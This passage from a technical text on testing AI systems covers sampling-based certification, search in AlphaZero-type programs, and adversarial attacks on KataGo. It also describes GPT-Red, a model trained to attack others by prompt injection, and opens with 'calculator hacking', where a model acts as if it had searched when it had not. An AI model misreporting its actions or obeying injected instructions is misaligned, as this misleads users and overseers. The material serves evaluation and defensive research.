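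The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The team attributes most of its large errors to differences between the software in the simulation and the software in use. Engineers may be able to fix these differences, but a simulation could still miss rare failures because its sample is too small. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

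### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also certify that a classifier's answer is stable around a particular input. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to every value of an image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the most common class. Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies receive that class, and p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within this distance:

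R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

A share p of the area under a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. The distance R is Euclidean, meaning it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

The formula for the radius comes from the worst case. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the most copies change class when the boundary between classes is flat and perpendicular to the movement. If a share p of the copies start on the near side of that boundary, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud. Once the centre reaches the boundary, half of the copies are on the far side and the most common class can change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that no other arrangement of classes gives a smaller radius.

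Engineers cannot run every possible noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample. Suppose 100,000 copies all receive the same class, and the engineers accept an error probability of 0.001. The zero-failure calculation, with 0.001 in place of 0.05, shows that p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would increase it only to about 4.35σ. More noise increases the radius faster but also makes the images harder to classify.

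With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, the radius is about 0.95. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who stays within that radius could change a single value by almost its full range. If the attacker changed all 150,528 values equally, each could move by only about 0.0025, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels.

Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size, whereas deterministic proofs become much harder as networks grow. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and certified the correct class for 49% of images against any change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system has to run the network many times for each image. It also covers only small changes to one image, and the certified class may be wrong.

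### Certificates for a whole distribution

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee about new inputs from the same source as a set of labelled examples. Suppose a hospital has 999 labelled scans that played no part in training a classifier. For each scan, its engineers calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right diagnosis. They use the 950th smallest score as a threshold. For a new scan, the system lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold. The score of the right diagnosis is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places among the other 999 scores, so the list has at least a 95% chance of containing that diagnosis.

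This guarantee holds for any classifier, although a poor one will produce long lists. The 95% is an average over all patients. If children make up 5% of the scans, the lists could include the right diagnosis for 99% of adults but only 19% of children and still meet the guarantee. The hospital can set a separate threshold for children if it has enough labelled scans of them.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for certifying the behaviour of language models. A Lumos program defines a distribution of prompts, for example by following random paths through a network of related questions and turning each path into a conversation. The system draws independent prompts, counts the acceptable answers and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval. This extends the zero-failure calculation to any number of failures and gives both lower and upper limits on the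 failure rate.

The certificates showed that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave incorrect and unsafe responses at least 90% of the time on driving scenarios with right turns in rainy weather. The language model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given adversarial prompts. High lower limits like these are strong evidence against using a model for the task, but a low upper limit would be weaker evidence in its favour, because it would cover only the prompts that the Lumos program can generate, and users may write very different ones.

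## How self-play and search change what is evaluated

An image classifier does the same calculation every time it receives the same picture. Many game-playing programs instead combine a network with a search through possible future moves, so they may choose a different move given more computing time. They also produce training data by playing against themselves. Researchers have measured the effects of both features in detail, especially in chess and Go.

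### How an AlphaZero-type system works

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Its network, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, called the move's prior. It also outputs a value, v, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

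Before each move, the program uses these outputs to build a tree of possible continuations:

1. It starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position.
3. The program adds the new value to the running average of every move on the path. It reverses the sign at each step, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

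Each repetition is one visit. When the visits run out, the program plays the move it has visited most. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for choosing "promising" moves in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program based on AlphaZero. At each position, the search follows the move a with the highest score:

Q(a) + cP(a)√N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, and P(a) is its prior. N(a) is the number of visits to that move, N is the number of visits to all moves from the position, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term is larger for moves with a high prior, but it shrinks as a move is visited more, so the search gradually shifts to other moves.

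To train the network, AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, with 800 visits before each move. Suppose the visits to three moves are 600, 150 and 50. The network's probabilities for that position then have targets of 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%. The target for its value is the final result of the game, z. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the following quantity, plus a small penalty for large weights:

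(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here π(a) is the move's share of the visits and p(a) is the network's probability for it. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and the improved network then guides a better search. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games against itself in nine hours. It then beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, in a match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

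### How the search budget changes the move

Suppose c is 1.5, and the network gives move A a prior of 0.9 and move B a prior of 0.01. The search has visited only A so far, and it assumes that B has the same value as A. B gets its first visit when its score passes A's:

1.5 × 0.01 × √N > 1.5 × 0.9 × √N / (1 + N)

This happens after about 90 visits. If A's value is 0.1 higher than the value assumed for B, it takes about 180. If B's prior is also only 0.001, it takes about 6,100.

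Now suppose A leads to a draw and B is a winning move, and the network evaluates B as winning as soon as the search tries it. In the equal-value case, B receives every visit after the 90th and overtakes A at about the 180th. With the same network, the program therefore plays A on a budget of 100 visits and B on a budget of 200.

Sandmann and colleagues measured this effect on 8,648 chess puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong without search. They counted a puzzle as solved if the program played the right first move. The search budget is the number of nodes, or positions in the search tree. With one node, the program plays the network's top choice.

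| Search budget (nodes) | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

The program fails about nine times as often with 128 nodes as with 2,048, which shows how much a result can depend on the search budget. These percentages do not describe ordinary chess, because the team selected puzzles that the network fails.

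### Testing the network and the search together

A property of the network may not hold for the whole program. Search corrected nearly all of the network's mistakes on those puzzles, so a counterexample for the network may be harmless in the program. Search can also introduce mistakes, though it rarely does. With a search of eight nodes, the program missed a handful of the 23,601 puzzles that the network solves alone.

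Proving a property of the network and search together is much harder than proving it for the network alone. Verifying monotonicity by joining two copies of a network already doubles the number of ReLUs, and a search of 800 visits may run the network 800 times, with each result affecting which position the search evaluates next.

Silver and colleagues suggest that errors in the network's values tend to cancel out because the search averages over many positions. Errors cancel less well if the network makes the same mistake throughout a family of positions. In 49 of the 8,648 puzzles, the search that Leela uses in training failed to favour the winning move. In most of these, the network wrongly judged the position after that move to be losing, so the search visited it only a few times.

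A test report needs to state the search budget as well as the version of the network. A time limit alone is not enough, because a faster computer makes more visits per second. In training, AlphaZero made 800 visits per move, which took 40 milliseconds. In the match against Stockfish, it had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly 5 million per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the Go program KataGo without search plays like a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

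In self-play, Leela adds random noise to the priors of the available moves and evaluates each move at least once. It does neither in normal use, so it is more likely to miss a good move with a low prior. Leela can also stop searching early if no other move can overtake the leading one, so it may use less than the stated budget.

Reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, also behave differently depending on how much computation they use at run time. For example, Kim and colleagues' failure rates for gpt-oss-20b-low apply to that model at low reasoning effort. Sandmann and colleagues compare the training of these models with Leela's. The model writes several chains of reasoning for each problem, and training makes the steps in successful chains more likely, so the network learns to produce what a search has found, as in AlphaZero.

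Tree search can favor a move the model first rated unlikely if it discovers that the move has a high value, whereas independent sampling finds a correct chain of reasoning only as often as the model produces one. If one attempt in 100 is correct, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct answer. If one in 10,000 is correct, the chance is 1%. An evaluation of a model sampled this way should state the length limit for each attempt, the number of attempts and how the system chose among them.

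### Look-ahead inside the network

A network can learn to calculate future moves internally, so turning off the search does not remove all look-ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without its search, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network does not. They counted each player's moves separately, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

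Leela's network keeps a separate list of internal values for each of the 64 squares. The team made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the values for one square from the changed board into the run on the original board. If this greatly reduced the probability the network assigned to the right move, the network was relying on information stored at that square.

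The network's choice of first move depended unusually heavily on the square where the third move would land. In one layer, replacing that square's values reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares not directly involved averaged only 0.55. A probe (a simple model that reads information from a network's internal values) predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

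*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these methods to the seventh move, the player's own fourth. The probe's accuracy fell for moves further ahead and was low for the seventh, though still better than for a random network. The results also depended on the type of position, including whether it led to checkmate. In puzzles with two good first moves, disrupting the information about one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one line. Cruz could not determine whether the network's look-ahead is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

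The network may not play the move that its look-ahead finds. Sandmann and colleagues read off the network's preferred move after each layer. In all 8,648 puzzles that it fails, an earlier layer had preferred the right move, but later layers replaced it. Jenner and colleagues' kinds of test also found look-ahead in these puzzles. In 87.3% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

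When the team adjusted the network's internal values to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. With the same change, it solved 519 more puzzles in a separate set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Evidence that a network calculates the right answer internally is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it does.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports longer plans in a network with 1.29 million parameters that learned the game by trial and reward, without tree search. A probe for the direction in which each box would move predicted at least 90% of these moves 50 steps in advance.

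To test whether the network uses this plan, the team changed the internal values that the probe reads. The boxes then moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases on average. The network often avoided new directions that would have ruined the level. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate was 82.5%.

The network also uses extra computing time to improve its plan. Six extra computation steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, but the benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Without this extra time, the network sometimes walks in circles before it pushes a box, and its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. The six extra steps removed about 75% of the early circles. So a tester who fixes the computation per move may still not control how much the component uses before an important choice.

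Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares several plans and picks the best, but they had low confidence in this result. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a network of the same type appears to extend several plans in parallel and evaluate them.

The planning also has limits. The network learned on 10 by 10 levels, and after Taufeeque and colleagues adapted its output stage to larger boards, it solved long zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however much extra computation it received. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a plan on a 40 by 40 level faded after 10 to 15 squares.

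### Training data that nobody chose

Learning assurance includes checks on whether the training data cover the operational domain. In self-play, the network and its search generate almost every position in the data. Engineers set the rules and the amounts of noise and search, but not the situations the network encounters. The network's opponent improves along with it, so mistakes that only a weak or unusual player would make may become rare in the data.

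Silver and colleagues found some evidence of broad coverage. AlphaZero frequently played each of the 12 most popular human chess openings during training, and it beat Stockfish in matches starting from each of them. However, this check covers only openings that people already knew.

The puzzles that Leela's network fails probably never occurred in its training. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on them, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the right answers. Engineers can add missing positions to training by starting some self-play games from them, but they first have to know which positions are missing.

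### What an Elo rating measures

Developers usually report a game program's strength as an Elo rating, which summarises its results against other players in one number. In the standard formula, a player rated D points above an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). This probability is 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead.

A player's rating measures skill relative to a particular pool of players, as *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) points out. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any predicted game results. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets the rating of perfect play to zero, which is possible only because a program can play the board game Hex perfectly on small boards.

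The choice of pool can also distort the ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that Elo's predictions can quickly become less accurate when near-copies of a player join the pool. Silver and colleagues calculated AlphaZero's ratings from matches among versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and a baseline program for each game. Versions from neighbouring stages probably play alike.

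Elo also assumes that one number per player is enough to predict every match. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time. Ratings that fit these two results predict that A beats C 57% of the time, but A actually wins 90% of the time.

The problem is worse when skill is not transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. If one rock-paper-scissors player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, all three would have the same Elo rating. Equal ratings predict even matches, but in each pairing the same player always wins. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that Elo can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if they contain no cyclic component. It proposes giving each player a list of numbers alongside the rating to represent the cycles.

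Elo would be a safer guide to the strongest programs if cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, disappeared at high skill levels. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that cycles grow between beginner and average play, then shrink as skill rises further. *JiangJun* (2023) found this pattern in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the strongest cycles at middle levels. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo at superhuman settings and lose to amateurs, which is a clear exception at the top. A high rating is good evidence that a program will beat opponents like those it was rated against, but it does not limit how badly the program can do against a different kind of opponent.

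### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses, relative to perfect play, against the opponent best able to beat it rather than against its usual opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, perfect play averages 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can win every game with paper. Playing rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Playing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

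In theory, self-play should reduce exploitability, because a player that practises against itself faces an opponent that benefits from its weaknesses. In one idealised version, each new strategy is the best response to the average of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, this average provably approaches unexploitable play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also expect ordinary self-play to remove the weaknesses that are easiest to find.

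AlphaZero departs from the ideal by playing against its latest network instead of an average of all its earlier strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that responds only to its latest strategy would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, accepted a new version only if it won 55% of its games against the best one so far, but every step of this cycle would pass that test. Some developers instead train against all previous versions, an approach that *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes for games with cycles.

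The responses are also far from perfect. A search of 800 visits may never try a strong reply with a low prior, and the network then learns from a search that missed it. Even 44 million training games cover only a tiny fraction of the possible chess positions, which *Learning to Play* (2026) puts at about 10⁴⁷, so the network must generalise to the rest.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as chess or Go, because finding the best response would require a search through the whole game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead train an opponent to play as well as it can against one fixed program. Their estimates approached the true exploitability in small games. In large games, the opponent's gain is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might gain more.

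## Searching for worst-case failures in game-playing systems

Evaluators can look for a game program's worst failures by training an opponent, called an adversary, specifically to beat it. The adversary's strategy is called an adversarial policy, and the program under test is called the victim.

### Training an opponent as a test

Wang and colleagues tested the Go program KataGo in four steps:

1. They froze the victim, so that its network no longer changed.
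2. They trained a new network, the adversary, in games against the victim. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit the victim and not to imitate it.
3. They raised the difficulty in stages. The adversary first played early versions of the victim without search, then later versions, then the latest version with more and more visits.
4. They measured the adversary's win rate at several victim search budgets, and reported how much compute its training had taken.

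In self-play, the search can use its own network to predict the opponent's replies. An adversary's search would mispredict the victim's moves this way, because the victim plays differently, so on the victim's turns the search takes a move from the victim's network. This treats the victim as if it played without search. Simulating the victim's full search would be more accurate but would multiply the computation by the victim's number of visits.

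The adversary needs to run the victim's network on positions it chooses, but it does not need the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program can do this. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

An adversary's win rate means little unless we know how much compute its training took, because someone could attack any program by training a stronger one. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an adversary that took little compute to train and beat the victim program without being a good player. The clearest sign that an adversary wins without playing well is that it loses to amateurs but beats a victim that beats strong humans.

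The win rate also gives a lower bound on exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the victim's exploitability is at least 2w − 1, where w is the adversary's win rate. For a win rate of 97%, this bound is 0.94. A win rate of 42% gives no useful bound, since a copy of the victim would win half its games. It can still reveal a serious fault if the adversary is so weak that it should win almost no games.

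Testers also need to look at how the adversary wins. In one later training run, the software stopped games after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games, and 59% of them reached the limit. The researchers first counted these games as losses for the adversary, then penalized them more heavily than ordinary losses, and the share fell to zero.

### The attacks on KataGo

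In Go, two players take turns placing stones, usually on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The team fixed this weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

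They then repeated the procedure against the repaired program. Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which they put at 14% of KataGo's training compute. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later put it at 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and the repair made little difference. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 visits, while an earlier estimate was 128, so KataGo is superhuman at 512 visits or more by either estimate.

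The second adversary wins by capturing a ring of stones, known as a cyclic group. It first places a small group where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. Then it surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. The adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and removes the whole ring from the board, which usually decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

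Amateurs beat this adversary because they capture the inner group in time. More search only partly protected KataGo. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. With so few games, the true rate behind the 72% could be from about 58% to 84%. Even if it were 58%, search would be an impractical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

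Other superhuman Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but its search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than theirs. People adapted the method much better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

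KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

### Three defences

In December 2022, to defend the program, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell to 0%, but rose to 92% after Tseng and colleagues resumed its training against the defended program. This extra training took 8% as much compute as the defence and changed the adversary's strategy only slightly.

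The team also found a different weakness, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. Normally KataGo could take one stone back, but here the recapture would repeat an earlier board, which the "superko" rule forbids. An adversary group that had looked certain to die then survives. The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's online summary, KataGo's developer says the network's predictions in these positions do not change when the superko rule changes. The same shape is common in ordinary games and usually harmless, so he suspects the network has overgeneralised from those games. The mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, so search can correct it more easily than it can correct mistakes about cyclic groups.

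In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and a retuned cyclic attack to the program's training. By May, the retuned attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues retuned an older cyclic adversary for 293 GPU-days, and it won 56% of games against the May version of KataGo at 65,536 visits.

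Their second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The team then retrained the adversary against the improved program. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds. But the ninth adversary won 42% of games against the final program at 65,536 visits.

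The team also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the compute that went into the hardened program. This adversary also used a cyclic attack, and it beat the hardened program in 81% of games at 512 visits. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 program beat the hardened one in 66% of games.

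The third defence used a different type of network. Leading Go programs have relied on convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. A vision transformer can relate any point to any other from the start, so the researchers hoped it would handle large rings better. They trained one from scratch by self-play until it reached top human level at 32,768 visits. The original adversary still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retuned one won 78% at 65,536 visits.

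The table below shows Tseng and colleagues' main results. The last column compares the adversary's total training compute, including that of any earlier version it started from, with the victim's.

| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's win rate, by victim visits | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2023 | Retuned cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 13% |
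| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Retuned cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Trained on cyclic and gift positions, May 2024 | Retuned cyclic | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
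| Vision transformer | Retuned cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The 467% overstates the transformer's success because the team had trained it for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo. The retuning alone took about 400 GPU-days.

A later design looks more promising. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They took positions from 24 games in which Wang and colleagues' adversary had set up a ring, and played on from each one 30 times. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70.4% of these games and the mixed network in 23.9%. However, Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against the new network, and KataGo's first defence, which also stopped the original adversary, failed once the adversary could adapt.

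### Why the weakness persists

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause because it may leave unusual positions unexplored. KataGo's developer confirms that cyclic groups are rare in self-play.

But self-play cannot be the whole explanation, because Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human players and still lost most of its games from the ring positions. Cyclic groups are presumably rare in human games too, which suggests the problem is a shortage of examples in both kinds of training data.

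Another possible cause is the way networks represent a group. The developer has suggested that a convolutional network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Convolution is not the only cause, because the transformer lost too, but Ju and colleagues' results suggest that the network's design still matters. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal values on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring. The values were similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Training on cyclic positions changed the network in much the same places.

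KataGo may also need more adversarial training. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any one fixed attack as quick and easy. But there are a huge number of cyclic positions, which differ in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and the number of empty points around each group. The developer expects any one adversary to stop searching after finding one or two weak spots. Covering the rest would take many adversaries, and in the nine-round experiment the attacks used 18 times as much compute as the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing attacks that need less compute, so that a program can train against many more of them.

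Scarce examples and poor generalisation together explain most of these results. The weakness arose because examples were scarce, but scarcity does not explain why the hardened program still lost to a new variation after training on nine rounds of cyclic attacks. A person who understands one cyclic attack can easily defend against the others. Nobody has yet shown how much adversarial training would be enough, or whether any amount would.

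### Evidence that robustness can improve

The defences did make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues needed another 1,155 GPU-days to retune their adversary against KataGo's first defence, and it then won only 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The fresh adversary that beat the nine-round program at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096, and further training had stopped improving it. An operator who could run the extra search would be well protected against that adversary, but not against the ninth adversary.

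Tseng and colleagues propose three ways to measure such progress. The first is whether a person of ordinary skill could have avoided the losing mistake. The second is the compute needed to train a successful adversary, though an experiment can only give an upper limit, because an attack that needs less may exist. The third is how quickly extra search reduces the adversary's win rate. They compared this with how quickly the same extra search helped the victim against a copy of itself whose search was held fixed. Extra search helped less against the strongest adversaries than against the copy, so none of the defended programs did well on this measure.

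Search had a similar effect in games against opponents trained by Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report that one of these opponents beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica played without search, but in 65% when the replica searched with 800 visits.

In some games, training itself appears to reduce exploitability. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a program, Solly, on a small version of Liar's Poker. Three players each hold three hidden digits and bid on how often a digit appears across all the hands. The team froze Solly at different stages of training and trained new opponents against each version. A player who won every round with a successful bid would gain 2 units per round. The opponents gained about 1.0 against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones.

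These gains are only lower bounds on exploitability, so the fall could also mean that weaknesses had become harder to find. Dewey and colleagues found that an opponent with hidden layers four times as large gained no more, which makes this explanation less likely. The result is still much weaker evidence about Go, because reduced Liar's Poker is a far smaller game and Solly's training algorithm, unlike KataGo's, was designed to approach unexploitable play in two-player games.

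### Adding meaningless stones

Testers can also look for individual positions that a program misjudges, without training an opponent. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues added one or two stones to positions from real games, choosing stones that should make no difference, such as one deep inside territory that a player already controls. This is a form of metamorphic testing, since the right move should stay the same.

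They used KataGo with 800 visits as a judge. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed the judge's estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1. The test exposed an error if the program's estimate for the altered position then differed from the judge's by at least 0.5. Running the judge on every altered position would take too long, but the two conditions together imply a cheaper check. If v is the program's estimate for the altered position and V is the judge's for the original, then:

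|v − V| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The judge has to evaluate the original position only once, and this check ruled out more than 99% of the candidates.

In each of 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, adding two stones could mislead KataGo's network when it ran without search. When KataGo searched with 50 visits, the added stones changed its estimate of who was winning in 58% of the games and led it to choose a losing move in 68%. The attacks succeeded less often as the search grew. Amateur players checked a sample of 100 cases from all the experiments and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could confirm every wrong move made by a network alone, but only 70% of those made by programs with search, whose mistakes were subtler.

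These positions are less realistic than they look, because KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves, and the added stones make it appear that KataGo has just played a pointless move. Lan and colleagues found that the programs relied heavily on the last move. When they averaged the network's predictions over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move fell from 84% to 58%. Wang and colleagues add that an opponent able to dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win. The tests expose errors that developers can use for training. A trained adversary also shows that an opponent can cause such errors in a real game.

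*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another method, MADRID, which searches for situations that a fixed program handles badly. It works with any type of program and needs no training, so it takes much less computation than training an adversary.

### Self-play attacks on language models

OpenAI now uses self-play to find faults in language models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to attack others, mainly by prompt injection. In the most common form of prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

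The attacking model, GPT-Red, and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red can edit only a limited part of what a defender reads, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting an attack. It earns a reward only if the attack succeeds and follows the rules of the exercise. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. The training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

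In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies, much as each Go adversary did. Training against several defenders led it to search for each one's weaknesses. In scenarios from a public competition not used in its training, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human contestants.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on kinds of attack and task that the team had left out of that training. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, and none of the human contestants' original attacks worked. Wallace and colleagues say robustness remains far from solved. GPT-Red has had less practice with images, long conversations and attempts to make a model break its content rules, and people may think of kinds of attack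 it does not try.

The Go experiments suggest caution about the 4% figure. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on its attacks. The hardened KataGo was in a similar position when it faced adversaries from earlier rounds, which it usually beat. A harder test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it. OpenAI's team found that attackers trained against a fixed defender did better against that defender but worse against others. Such attackers are less useful for improving a series of models but well suited to testing a model before its release.

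## Checking answers that evaluators cannot judge

Testing depends on an oracle, a way to determine whether an answer is right, and testers have long had to deal with programs that lack one. Patel and Hierons trace the term "non-testable systems" for such programs to a 1981 paper. A component that outperforms its evaluators creates the same problem, even when the evaluators can attempt every question.

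Suppose a component answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an evaluator answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 questions they disagree on 260, and the evaluator is right about 180 of those. If a new version of the component answers 99% correctly, it disagrees with the evaluator on 108 questions and is right about 99 of them. An evaluator who counted every disagreement as an error would report the new version's accuracy as 89.2%, and even a perfect component would score only 90%.

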